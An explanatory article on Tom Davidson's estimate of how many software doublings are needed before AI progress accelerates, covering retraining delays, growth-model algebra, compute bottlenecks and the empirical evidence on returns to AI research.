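# How many software doublings AI progress needs to speed up when models must be retrained

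## Why retraining matters to the pace of AI progress

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, while the stock of computer hardware stays the same. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". One obstacle is that developers train each leading model from scratch, which takes months. Many of the ideas that AI systems find in the meantime cannot make those systems better researchers until a new model has been trained.

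In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimated how many times AI software must double before the pace of progress doubles. He estimated about five times if better software takes effect at once, and about six if developers must train every new model from scratch. Davidson called the piece a "rough research note" and its conclusions tentative.

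### Software and efficiency

Daniel Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) counts nearly everything that improves AI, apart from hardware, as software. This includes the neural network's design, the training algorithm, the methods for obtaining good data, and the fine-tuning that fits a trained model to a particular role. It also includes the "scaffolding" around a model, such as a program that gives it a web browser or links several models into an agent.

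Part of software progress is doing the same thing with less computation. Training efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a given capability, and runtime efficiency is how little they need to run the finished model.

A gain in training efficiency can be used to make a model more capable or to shorten its training. Suppose a developer's data centre delivers 100 units of computation in a three-month training run, and researchers find an algorithm that doubles training efficiency. If the developer repeats the three-month run, the new model will be as capable as one trained on 200 units with the old algorithm. Those 200 units are the run's effective training compute, which is the computation used multiplied by training efficiency. Alternatively, the developer can stop after 50 units, about six and a half weeks in, with a model as capable as the old one. A developer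 who wants both a better model and a shorter run has to split the gain between them. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain, of which a developer uses a factor of three to shorten training and a factor of ten to make the model more powerful.

Doubling runtime efficiency, by contrast, lets the data centre run 2,000 copies of a model instead of 1,000. Some runtime gains, such as quantisation (storing a model's internal numbers at lower precision), apply to a model that already exists.

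Improvements in what a model can do are harder to place on the same scale. Eth and Davidson count a capability improvement as a software doubling if it adds as much to the AIs' total cognitive output for research as doubling efficiency would, which is like running twice as many copies on the same hardware. This is convenient, but there is no settled way to work out how many ordinary researchers a more capable one is worth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar assumption, that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to capability gains from more efficient training, and calls it "potentially questionable".

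### The feedback loop after full automation

People now direct AI research, with help from AI systems. AI R&D will be fully automated once AI can do all the research and engineering that improves AI software. Forethought calls such a system ASARA, short for "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation". After full automation, every software improvement makes the AI workforce looking for the next one larger or more capable.

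That workforce could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough hardware to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a fragment of text about the size of a short word). In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million researcher-days of work each day, whereas frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. Chan and colleagues say their estimate could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

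The estimate assumes that an expert-level AI would need about as much computation to run as current systems do, which may be wrong at first. Eth and Davidson point out that early systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of a few thousand people. They expect efficiency gains to reduce the computation needed soon afterwards.

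A sudden increase in the workforce speeds up research once. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that software efficiency doubles about every six months, and they suggest, as a ballpark figure, that it might double every month or two after full automation. Whether progress then keeps getting faster depends on whether the AI workforce grows faster than new ideas become harder to find.

They illustrate this with AIs that write papers. At the start, one AI writes one paper a month, and the ideas in two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two AIs write in three months. The third takes 18 papers, which four AIs write in 4.5 months. Progress keeps slowing because the number of papers needed grows faster than the number of AIs.

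If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, two AIs write the next three papers in 1.5 months, and four AIs write the 4.5 papers after that in just over 1.1 months. Each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The lengths 2, 1.5, 1.125 and so on add up to eight months, so in theory software would become infinitely good eight months after full automation. No real technology could do that, and Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to slow progress eventually, though they do not know how far off those limits are. The boundary between fizzling and accelerating is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, so that every doubling takes two months.

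The example holds hardware constant, as do Forethought's more elaborate growth models. Although developers are expected to keep buying chips, this assumption addresses a common argument that chip design and chip factories would hold AI back and so prevent an intelligence explosion. If software can accelerate progress on its own, slow chip production would do little to prevent one. Software improvements also feed back into AI research sooner. Chan and colleagues observe that a company can use an improved AI for research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

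Software progress also matters for policy. Most proposals for governing AI rely on hardware, for instance by requiring safety tests for models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and rapid software progress would soon make such thresholds out of date. Leaving out new chips probably understates how fast AI would improve overall. But a fixed stock of chips also constrains software progress, because it limits how many experiments researchers can run to test their ideas.

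### The retraining objection

In the paper-writing example, a new idea takes effect as soon as the AIs have finished the papers. Large AI models take longer to benefit from a new idea. Their main capabilities have traditionally come from pretraining, a long phase in which a language model learns to predict text. A shorter phase of fine-tuning follows. An idea for a better training algorithm doesn't improve a model that has already been through both phases, so the old model keeps doing the research until the next training run ends. When Davidson wrote his note in March 2025, training a leading model took about three months.

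In the accelerating version of the example, four AIs are at work after 3.5 months. If each gain took effect at once, the next three months would bring almost four more doublings. If the four AIs must instead wait three months for a retrained successor, they write 12 papers in that time, enough for just over two doublings. The loss grows as the process speeds up, because research gets faster while the training run still takes three months. Once the AIs can double software in a week, the training run takes up nearly the whole cycle, and further gains in research speed barely shorten it.

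Eth and Davidson treat retraining as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, alongside the limit that fixed hardware places on experiments. They conclude that it would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. Developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. They could also rely more on prompting, scaffolding and light fine-tuning, none of which requires a new model. Developers also choose the length of a run partly on business grounds, weighing the price of computation against the value of finishing early, which is much higher when a model goes out of date within weeks. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that all of this might fail, because long runs might turn out to be indispensable or sustained progress might leave no room to keep shortening them.

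Eighteen months later, in September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that training runs can take three months or more and that direct evidence on how much they would slow progress was still lacking. Their paper has more than 20 authors, including both Eth and Davidson.

### Doublings until the pace doubles

To measure how much retraining slows progress, Davidson counts how many times software must double before the pace of software progress also doubles. That pace is the number of software doublings per unit of time. A lower count means faster acceleration, because software has to improve less before progress is twice as fast. In the accelerating paper example, the count is about 2.4.

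The table restates some counts in other terms, assuming that the first doubling takes one month and that each later doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion.

| Software doublings until the pace doubles | Total software improvement by then | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Time until the pace has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 50% | 1 month |
| 2 | 4-fold | 71% | 1.7 months |
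| 5 | 32-fold | 87% | 3.9 months |
| 6 | 64-fold | 89% | 4.6 months |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 93% | 7.5 months |

Davidson's central estimate with no retraining is five doublings, which he derives from a standard growth model and rough data on past AI research. He thinks it could be as low as two or higher than ten. With retraining, the central estimate rises to six, because developers give up one doubling's worth of training efficiency to halve the length of the training run. On the table's assumptions, the pace then takes 4.6 months to double instead of 3.9, which is about 20% longer and agrees with the rough figure in Davidson's note.

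The extra doubling matters more when acceleration would otherwise be extreme. If software had to double only once without retraining, it would have to double twice with retraining, and the wait would be about 70% longer. Retraining therefore slows the most dramatic scenarios considerably and the middle one only slightly, provided that developers can trade efficiency for time at the rate Davidson supposes. The uncertainty about the starting figure, which ranges from two to more than ten, is also far larger than the single doubling that retraining adds.

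### Where the question stands

Forethought published the retraining note and Eth and Davidson's longer paper on the same day, 26 March 2025, though the longer paper's bibliography lists a draft of the note from 2024. The longer paper is about whether AI progress would accelerate at all, and the note addresses one objection to its answer.

In August 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden followed with Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which simulates progress after full automation and adds a ceiling on how good software can become. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would arrive in under one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. They report that their broad conclusions hold in a variant of the simulation where developers use part of their software progress to make training faster. They say they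 put little faith in the specific numbers.

No laboratory claims to have reached full automation. Anthropic's own figures, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*, have its model Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February; "leading" means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises, and in no area that Anthropic measured did Claude work entirely alone. The company compiled these self-reported figures from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

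METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from August to late October 2026 and concluded that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development, as Diario Popular reported in *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos de inteligencia*. Readers of METR's report cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

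## Counting software doublings when no retraining is needed

Davidson's figure of five comes from a semi-endogenous growth model in Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces such models to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, in which researchers produce new technology but ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, technology in Jones's model cannot keep growing even at a steady percentage rate. Steady growth requires a growing research workforce, which Jones attributed to population growth. Once AI R&D is fully automated, the workforce consists of software, so research can enlarge its own workforce.

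### The growth model

Davidson and Houlden use three equations:

- Software progress: dS/dt = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)
- Research input: R = (bL)^α · (cC)^(1−α)
- AI labour: L = d · S

S is the level of software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it rises. R is the total input to research, which combines L, the thinking that AI systems do, with C, the computing power available for experiments. C stays constant because the scenario holds hardware fixed. In the last equation, doubling S doubles L, which closes the feedback loop. The constants a, b, c and d set the units and the starting speed, but don't affect how many doublings it takes for the pace to double. (The constant d is unrelated to the d in dS/dt.)

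That number depends on three exponents.

| Exponent | What it measures | Median value | What the median implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | How much thinking matters relative to experiments | 0.5 | Twice the labour gives 1.41 times the research input |
| λ | How well research effort adds up when it happens in parallel | 0.6 | Twice the research input gives 1.52 times the pace |
| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find | 0.25 | Twice the software gives 0.84 times the pace, for the same research input |

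A value of λ below 1 reflects what economists call "stepping on toes", where researchers who work at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and wait for each other's results. Faster thinking avoids this problem. Davidson and Houlden estimate that when the first fully automated system is deployed, having 30 times as many researchers raises the pace of progress 2.8-fold, while thinking 30 times as fast raises it 5.5-fold. A software doubling is any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of copies, so on these figures an AI that thinks twice as fast counts as about 1.7 doublings.

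As for β, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up. They removed duplicate text from web training data, and they corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Each discovery can be made only once, so the next gain of equal size takes more work.

To see how the exponents combine, suppose software has just doubled. The AI workforce has also doubled, raising research input by a factor of 1.41. After allowing for duplicated work ("stepping on toes"), this makes progress 1.23 times as fast. But ideas are now harder to find, which multiplies the pace by 0.84. The net effect is 1.23 × 0.84, or about 1.035, so progress is only 3.5% faster than one doubling earlier. At that rate, software must double 20 times before the pace doubles.

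### From one doubling to the next

The general formula takes a few lines of algebra. Dividing the first equation by S gives the growth rate of software, g:

g = a · R^λ · S^(−β)

Research input R contains L raised to the power α, and L is proportional to S. R^λ therefore contains S raised to the power λα. Everything else in it is constant, so all the constants can go into a single number K:

g = K · S^(λα−β)

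When software doubles, g changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β). Software's doubling time is inversely proportional to g, so it changes by a factor of 2^(β−λα). Davidson and Houlden calculate each doubling time as log 2 divided by g, which ignores the small change in g during the doubling. An exact calculation gives the same ratio between successive doubling times.

They then replace the three exponents with two quantities:

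- p = λα, the returns to parallel labour. If the research workforce doubles overnight, the pace of progress doubles p times. With p = 0.3, it rises by a factor of 2^0.3, or 1.23.
- r = λα/β, the returns to software R&D. If cumulative research effort doubles, software doubles r times.

Cumulative effort means effort added up over time, so 200 people working for a year provide twice as much as 100 people do. r is easiest to connect to the exponents in a field where human researchers do the work and their number grows at a steady rate. Software progress settles at a steady rate when the growing workforce exactly makes up for the growing difficulty of ideas, which happens when p times the growth rate of the workforce equals β times the growth rate of software. Software then grows r = p/β times as fast as the workforce. Davidson and Houlden prefer r to β because they can estimate r from past growth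 in researchers and in software.

Since β equals p/r, the exponent β − λα becomes p/r − p, and the rule for doubling times is:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r−1))

The pace has doubled once doubling times have halved. After N doublings they have changed by a factor of 2^(N·p(1/r−1)), and setting this equal to one half gives:

N = 1 / [p(1 − 1/r)]

An equivalent form is N = 1/(p − β). (Davidson and Houlden's appendix gives the reciprocal of N as p(1/r − 1), which has the opposite sign and would make N negative whenever progress accelerates.)

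Progress accelerates only if r is above 1, whatever the value of p. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes as long as the last, so the pace never doubles. This is the boundary case in the paper-writing example, where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

### The values that N can take

The table shows N for several values of r and p. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r, with a median of 1.2, and a range of 0.15 to 0.6 for p, with a median of 0.3. The bottom row shows the limit as r becomes very large.

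| r | N if p = 0.15 | N if p = 0.3 | N if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 1.9 | 14.1 | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | 11.1 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| 3.6 | 9.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| No limit | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Davidson's estimate of "very roughly 5" doublings corresponds to r = 2.5 and p = 0.3, for which the formula gives 5.6. With the same p, the median r of 1.2 in his paper with Houlden gives 20, and an r of 1.9, the highest of the recent central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite, gives 7.

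N is very sensitive to r when r is close to 1. Raising r from 1.2 to 1.9 cuts N by almost two thirds, whereas raising it from 2.5 to 3.6 cuts it by less than a fifth. Doubling p halves N at any given r, but keeping r fixed means β must double too. For example, if r stays at 2.5 while p rises from 0.3 to 0.6, β must rise from 0.12 to 0.24. If β stayed at 0.12, r would rise to 5 and N would fall to 2.1. Davidson and Houlden hold r fixed when they vary p because their best evidence is about r. To stay consistent with that evidence, a higher guess for p requires a higher guess for β.

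However large r becomes, N cannot fall below 1/p, because 1 − 1/r is always less than 1. In the "very aggressive scenario" in Davidson's retraining note, software has to double only once before the pace doubles. That would require p to be at least 1, well above the 0.15 to 0.6 range. The scenario lies just outside the model, because neither λ nor α can exceed 1, so p cannot either, and even with p at 1, N would fall to 1 only if β were zero. For that to happen, twice as many AIs would have to do exactly twice as much useful research, a shortage of computing power for experiments would have to make no difference, and ideas would have to stay as easy to find as ever. Within Davidson and Houlden's ranges, the lowest possible N is 2.3, close to the low figure of 2 in the retraining note.

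The paper-writing example, in which each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last, has an N of only 2.4 because it leaves out stepping on toes. Two AIs write exactly twice as many papers as one, so p is 1, and r is about 1.7. With the same r and a p of 0.3, N would be 8. Eth and Davidson make the same simplification in a projection that begins with a one-month doubling. Each later doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, which corresponds to r = 3, so the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With a p of 0.3, they would take about 26, 23, 20 and 17 days. Eth and Davidson acknowledge the omission, which makes the result look much more explosive.

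### When experiments hold research back

The formula for N also assumes that labour can always make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments. In the equation for research input, doubling the number of AIs raises research input by the same 41% whether each AI has a thousand chips for its experiments or a thousandth of one. Economists call this an elasticity of substitution of 1, and Davidson and Houlden describe the assumption as important.

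*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers different values of the elasticity. Above 1, an explosion driven by software alone looks at least possible. Below 1, fixed computing power limits research input, however many AIs there are. Each doubling of the AI workforce then adds less than the last, so p falls towards zero and N rises until progress stops accelerating. An explosion would require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. But in that case a constant number of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI. At an elasticity of 1, the condition for an explosion is equivalent to Davidson and Houlden's r > 1.

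### Why the model reaches infinity

Suppose r is 2.5 and p is 0.3, so N is 5.6, and the first software doubling after full automation takes one month. Each later doubling is then about 12% shorter than the one before.

| Software doubling | Time it takes | Months since full automation | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 month | 1.0 | 2-fold |
| 5th | 18 days | 4.0 | 32-fold |
| 10th | 10 days | 6.1 | about 1,000-fold |
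| 20th | 2.8 days | 7.8 | about a million-fold |
| 50th | 1.6 hours | 8.51 | about 10^15-fold |
| 100th | 11 seconds | 8.53 | about 10^30-fold |

The doubling times form a geometric series, 1 + 0.883 + 0.779 and so on, which sums to 1/(1 − 0.883), or about 8.5 months. In the model, infinitely many doublings fit into that time, so software becomes infinitely good. With N at 20 and the same first doubling time, this would take about 29 months.

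*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a general formula for the date of the singularity. The time left equals N divided by the current growth rate of software, so it halves whenever that growth rate doubles. In the example, the growth rate doubles after about 4.3 months, again after another 2.1 months, and again about a month after that. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* finds that acceleration and infinite software in finite time occur together in its model as well, because returns above 1 produce both.

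Using the model does not require believing that progress will become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects it to. He treats the date when the model reaches infinity as a sign that some factor missing from the equations must become dominant before then. In the example, AI systems would have to find, test and install the hundredth improvement in 11 seconds. The equations allow this because they include no minimum time for an experiment and no delay between finding better software and using it. Ord calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time, and he shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the generation time rapidly shrinks towards zero.

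World population is a precedent for accelerating growth. It took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). Extrapolating this trend once gave an infinite population in November 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, which appeared a month before that date, notes that the population is still finite. Even so, the accelerating curve had described a long stretch of history well. Ord similarly argues that such a curve may match AI progress for only a short time, yet describe a very large rise in capability during that time.

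Whether software reaches infinity at a finite date also depends on the exact form of the equation. Davidson and Houlden's model makes dS/dt proportional to S raised to a fixed power, 1 + 1/N, which is 1.18 in the example. (Ord uses the letter r for this power, so his r is not the same as theirs.) Ord considers an alternative in which dS/dt is proportional to S multiplied by its own logarithm. N would then keep rising. If the pace first doubled after five software doublings, it would double again after ten more and then after another 20, with each of these doublings of the pace taking the same amount of time. Software would still grow faster than any exponential, but it would never reach infinity. Data on AI research are nowhere near enough to distinguish between these two forms, since the difference shows up only after many doublings.

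### Adding a ceiling on software

To avoid the infinity, Davidson and Houlden add an upper limit on how good software can become on fixed hardware. They place this limit 6 to 16 years of AI progress, at recent rates, above the first fully automated system. At their conversion of four doublings a year, that is 24 to 64 doublings. In their simulation, r falls by a fixed amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the limit.

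N therefore rises as the doublings accumulate. Suppose again that r starts at 2.5, p is 0.3 and the first doubling takes a month, but that the ceiling is 50 doublings away. Each doubling then lowers r by 0.05.

| Doublings completed | r | N | Length of the next doubling | Months since full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 1 month | 0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 9.5 days | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 10 | 3.9 days | 8.3 |
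| 30 | 1.0 | Pace is steady | 2.5 days | 9.3 |
| 40 | 0.5 | Pace is falling | 5.1 days | 10.3 |
| 45 | 0.25 | Pace is falling | 26 days | 11.8 |

The ceiling makes hardly any difference for the first six months. After 8.5 months, software has doubled about 22 times and is roughly four million times better than at the start. Without a ceiling, it would have become infinitely good by then. Progress accelerates until r reaches 1, after 30 doublings, when it is 12 times as fast as it was just after full automation. It then slows down, gently at first and then abruptly, and the last doubling before the ceiling takes more than six years.

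Davidson and Houlden say their rule for lowering r is very specific and could be too aggressive or too conservative. If r stayed high until software was close to the ceiling, acceleration would last longer and the peak would be higher. If the best ideas ran out early, the peak would come sooner and be lower.

The ceiling matters much more when r starts near 1. At Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2, with p at 0.3 and the ceiling still 50 doublings away, N starts at 20. But r drops to 1 after about eight doublings, when the pace has risen by less than a fifth. The pace never doubles, and after the 20 doublings that the formula gives, progress is slower than at the start. Most of the rapid progress in this case comes from the one-off jump at full automation, which Davidson and Houlden put at a factor of about eight.

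## The evidence behind the estimate of five doublings

Davidson's figure of five uses an r of 2.5, which Davidson and Houlden describe as close to their median in the cases where progress accelerates. Their own range implies a lower median of about 1.9. They spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale, so it is as likely to lie between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2. The part of the range above 1 ends at 3.6, so its median is the square root of 3.6. Using 1.9 instead of 2.5, with p still at 0.3, raises N from 5.6 to 7.

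They spread p in the same way. If both vary independently, half of the accelerating cases start with an N above 8, and only about a quarter start with an N of 5 or less. These figures are calculated from the published ranges, and Davidson and Houlden don't report them. In about 40% of all cases, r is below 1 and the pace never doubles.

Eth and Davidson estimate that r is roughly 0.5 to 2 when hardware is constant, a range that excludes 2.5. An r of 2 gives an N of 6.7.

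### Estimates from past software research

Both Forethought papers start from work by Epoch, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch compared the growing number of computer-vision researchers with the falling amount of computation needed to train an image-recognition model. Between 2012 and 2022, training efficiency doubled about every nine months. Epoch's median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. With p at 0.3, the median gives an N of about 12. Even an r of 2.4 gives an N of 5.7, and with an r of 0.8 progress slows down.

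*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), another Epoch study, estimates r for the whole American economy. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research input grew by 5.15% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 0.27. A statistical model that allows for random fluctuations gives about 0.25.

Other fields of software give very different values. The table converts each one into an N, assuming that p is 0.3.

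| Field | r | N |
|---|---|---|
| US economy as a whole | 0.25 | Pace never doubles |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Pace never doubles |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 | 37 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers (programs that solve logic puzzles) | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 4.4 |

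The labels for 1.6 and 3.5 follow Eth and Davidson. Davidson and Houlden instead list 1.6 for "Boolean satisfiability" and 3.5 for "problem solvers", and leave out reinforcement learning. They probably split "Boolean satisfiability problem solvers" into two fields by mistake.

Eth and Davidson themselves calculated the figure for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by around 7% a year. They advise taking the result with "an especially large grain of salt". They give most weight to computer vision because it is closest to modern AI. They also report that a preliminary Epoch analysis found an r at least as high for large language models.

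### Adjusting r for fully automated research

Computer vision from 2012 to 2022 differs in several ways from fully automated AI research on fixed hardware. Davidson and Houlden make five adjustments for these differences. The adjustments first raise r from 1.4 to 4 and then lower it to 1.2.

| Adjustment | Calculation | r afterwards | N if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | Epoch's estimate | 1.4 | 12 |
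| Better training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting add further gains | × 1.45 | 4 | 4.4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | Judgement | 3 | 5 |
| Researchers can no longer exploit each new scale of hardware | × 9/16 | 1.7 | 8.1 |
| The easiest ideas run out before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 | 20 |

The adjustment for capability converts training efficiency into software doublings. If training efficiency doubles, a developer can train a more capable model on the same hardware and run that model with about 30% less computation. Small machine-learning experiments suggest the two benefits together are worth 1.7 software doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, giving more weight to the experiments. This is the most influential upward adjustment, and it depends on comparing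 a smarter researcher with a larger number of ordinary ones.

The factor of 1.45 is a guess. Fine-tuning and scaffolding have produced large gains, but those gains may diminish quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

The reduction from 4 to 3 is also a judgement. In the past, researchers had more computing power each year, so they could run more experiments of a given size. But the most important experiments use nearly as much computation as training a leading model. Leading models grew along with computing power, so the number of those experiments hardly rose.

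The growth model gives a rough check on this reduction. If labour and computing power matter equally and both grew at the same rate in the past, half of the measured progress came from computing power. Holding hardware constant would then cut r from 4 to 2. If instead only experiments near the size of a leading model matter, and their number stayed the same, r would remain at 4. Davidson and Houlden's choice of 3 is halfway between these two values.

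The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two doubling times for training efficiency in image recognition. Epoch found a doubling time of nine months, whereas OpenAI found 16 months when it held performance constant. Part of the faster progress Epoch measured may have come from algorithms that only became useful on larger machines. Progress on a fixed set of machines could still be somewhat faster than OpenAI's figure, because the hardware needed to reach a fixed level of performance shrinks over time.

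Davidson and Houlden account for the easiest ideas running out by assuming that software is about a factor of 10^10 below its ceiling and that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches that ceiling. They then subtract the decline they expect by 2030 from r. If full automation arrived in 2028, the same method would give a decline only about half as large, leaving r at roughly 1.45 and N at about 11.

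An N of exactly 5 corresponds to an r of 3, their estimate before the last two reductions. Davidson's "five" therefore fits a scenario where fixed hardware prevents researchers from running some experiments, but good ideas are as plentiful as in the past.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate r without counting gains in capability. They lower Epoch's 1.4 to about 1, because a gain in training efficiency often brings a smaller gain in runtime efficiency. They raise it to between 1 and 2 to include techniques such as distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. This estimate avoids the most speculative conversion, but N is 6.7 at the top of the range, and the pace never doubles at the bottom.

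### Weaknesses in the data

Estimates of r depend heavily on which people count as research input. Erdil and colleagues illustrate this with chess, where the input could be the people working on the best chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the small specialist group tends to grow faster because it starts from almost nothing. Counting only the specialists therefore makes research input seem to grow faster, which lowers r and raises N.

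Estimates of r may also credit growth in the number of researchers with progress that had other causes. Erdil and colleagues point out that software can improve because researchers have more computing power for experiments, or because neighbouring fields make discoveries. If an estimate attributes all of that progress to the growing workforce, its r is too high for a world in which only the AI workforce grows, and the true N would be higher.

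The American productivity data contain 67 annual observations, but research input and productivity rose together so closely that their correlation was 0.974. As a result, the observations contain only about as much information for separating λ from β as three independent ones would. They can still give a reasonable estimate of the ratio between λ and β, provided that research has some positive effect.

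But Erdil and colleagues could not establish even that effect with confidence. In their main test, a link this strong would appear about 13% of the time if the number of researchers made no difference to productivity. They conclude that anyone who believes research drove the growth needs other reasons to believe it. They had the same problem elsewhere, and write that often no measure of research input significantly improves a model's fit to the data.

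This is a weak argument for setting r or p to zero, because it would be strange if the people who write software had no effect on its quality. It is a better argument against treating 1.4 as a firm starting point. The flaws in the data could move N in either direction, although omitting computing power makes N look too low.

### Estimates of returns to parallel labour

There is even less evidence for p, the product of λ and α. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6 but say they are "not aware of good evidence" about it, and they offer no measurement to support their α of 0.5.

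Some evidence supports a λ below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis of earlier studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Those studies covered research in general, so they are weak evidence of how well thousands of copies of one AI would divide their work.

Evidence on α is mixed. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews with AI researchers for *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress. The researchers estimated that their progress would slow by 40% if they had a tenth of the computing power. In the growth model, this corresponds to an α of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, depending on whether λ applies to computing power as well as to labour. If λ stays at 0.6 and r at 2.5, N falls from 5.6 to about 4.

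Companies' spending suggests a smaller role for labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that a company minimising its costs will divide its spending according to how much each input contributes. The paper cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. An α of one third would lower p to 0.2 and raise N to 8.3, again with r at 2.5. But companies may misjudge the value of researchers, and the cost of developing one model is not a company's whole research budget.

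### Whether labour can replace experiments

All of these figures use an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power. If the elasticity is below 1, p falls and N rises as the AI workforce grows, because each AI has fewer chips for its experiments.

The table shows how large this effect could be. The calculation behind it tracks research input as the AI workforce grows and the number of chips stays the same. It assumes that r starts at 2.5 and p at 0.3, that labour and computing power are equally important at first, and that ideas get harder to find at a constant rate.

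| Elasticity of substitution | Software doublings until acceleration stops | Fastest pace, relative to the start | Software doublings until the pace doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never stops | No limit | 5.6 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 2.8 times | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 1.6 times | Never doubles |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 times | Never doubles |

An elasticity only slightly below 1 prevents the pace from ever doubling. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from changes in the price of labour relative to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

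One reason is that nobody knows how large experiments need to be. If better software lets researchers train a test model with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many tests. Eth and Davidson rely on this argument, and imagine algorithms so efficient that a researcher could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading system in 2020, on a laptop. But if researchers must test every idea at the scale of the newest models, and those models keep using all the available hardware, the number of useful experiments stays the same.

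Eth and Davidson give other reasons to expect workarounds. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of its training computation. A large AI workforce could check each experiment for bugs, choose the most informative tests and stop a run once the answer was clear. It could also concentrate on prompting and scaffolding, which need less computation. These workarounds would keep p from falling as far, but Eth and Davidson accept that using them may still slow progress and reduce r.

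Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments. This split shows how much developers value experiments, but it doesn't show how well labour could replace them, because a company with plenty of chips has less reason to use them sparingly.

Better evidence would require developers to vary labour and computing power separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of each. This would be expensive, but they suggest developers could reduce the cost by using AI labour instead of extra staff. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

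### Gains that depend on larger training runs or more data

Fixed hardware may also reduce the benefit of ideas that researchers have already found. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimated that pretraining algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold a year for frontier runs. If some gains appear only at large scale, past progress depended partly on the growth of training runs, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would progress more slowly.

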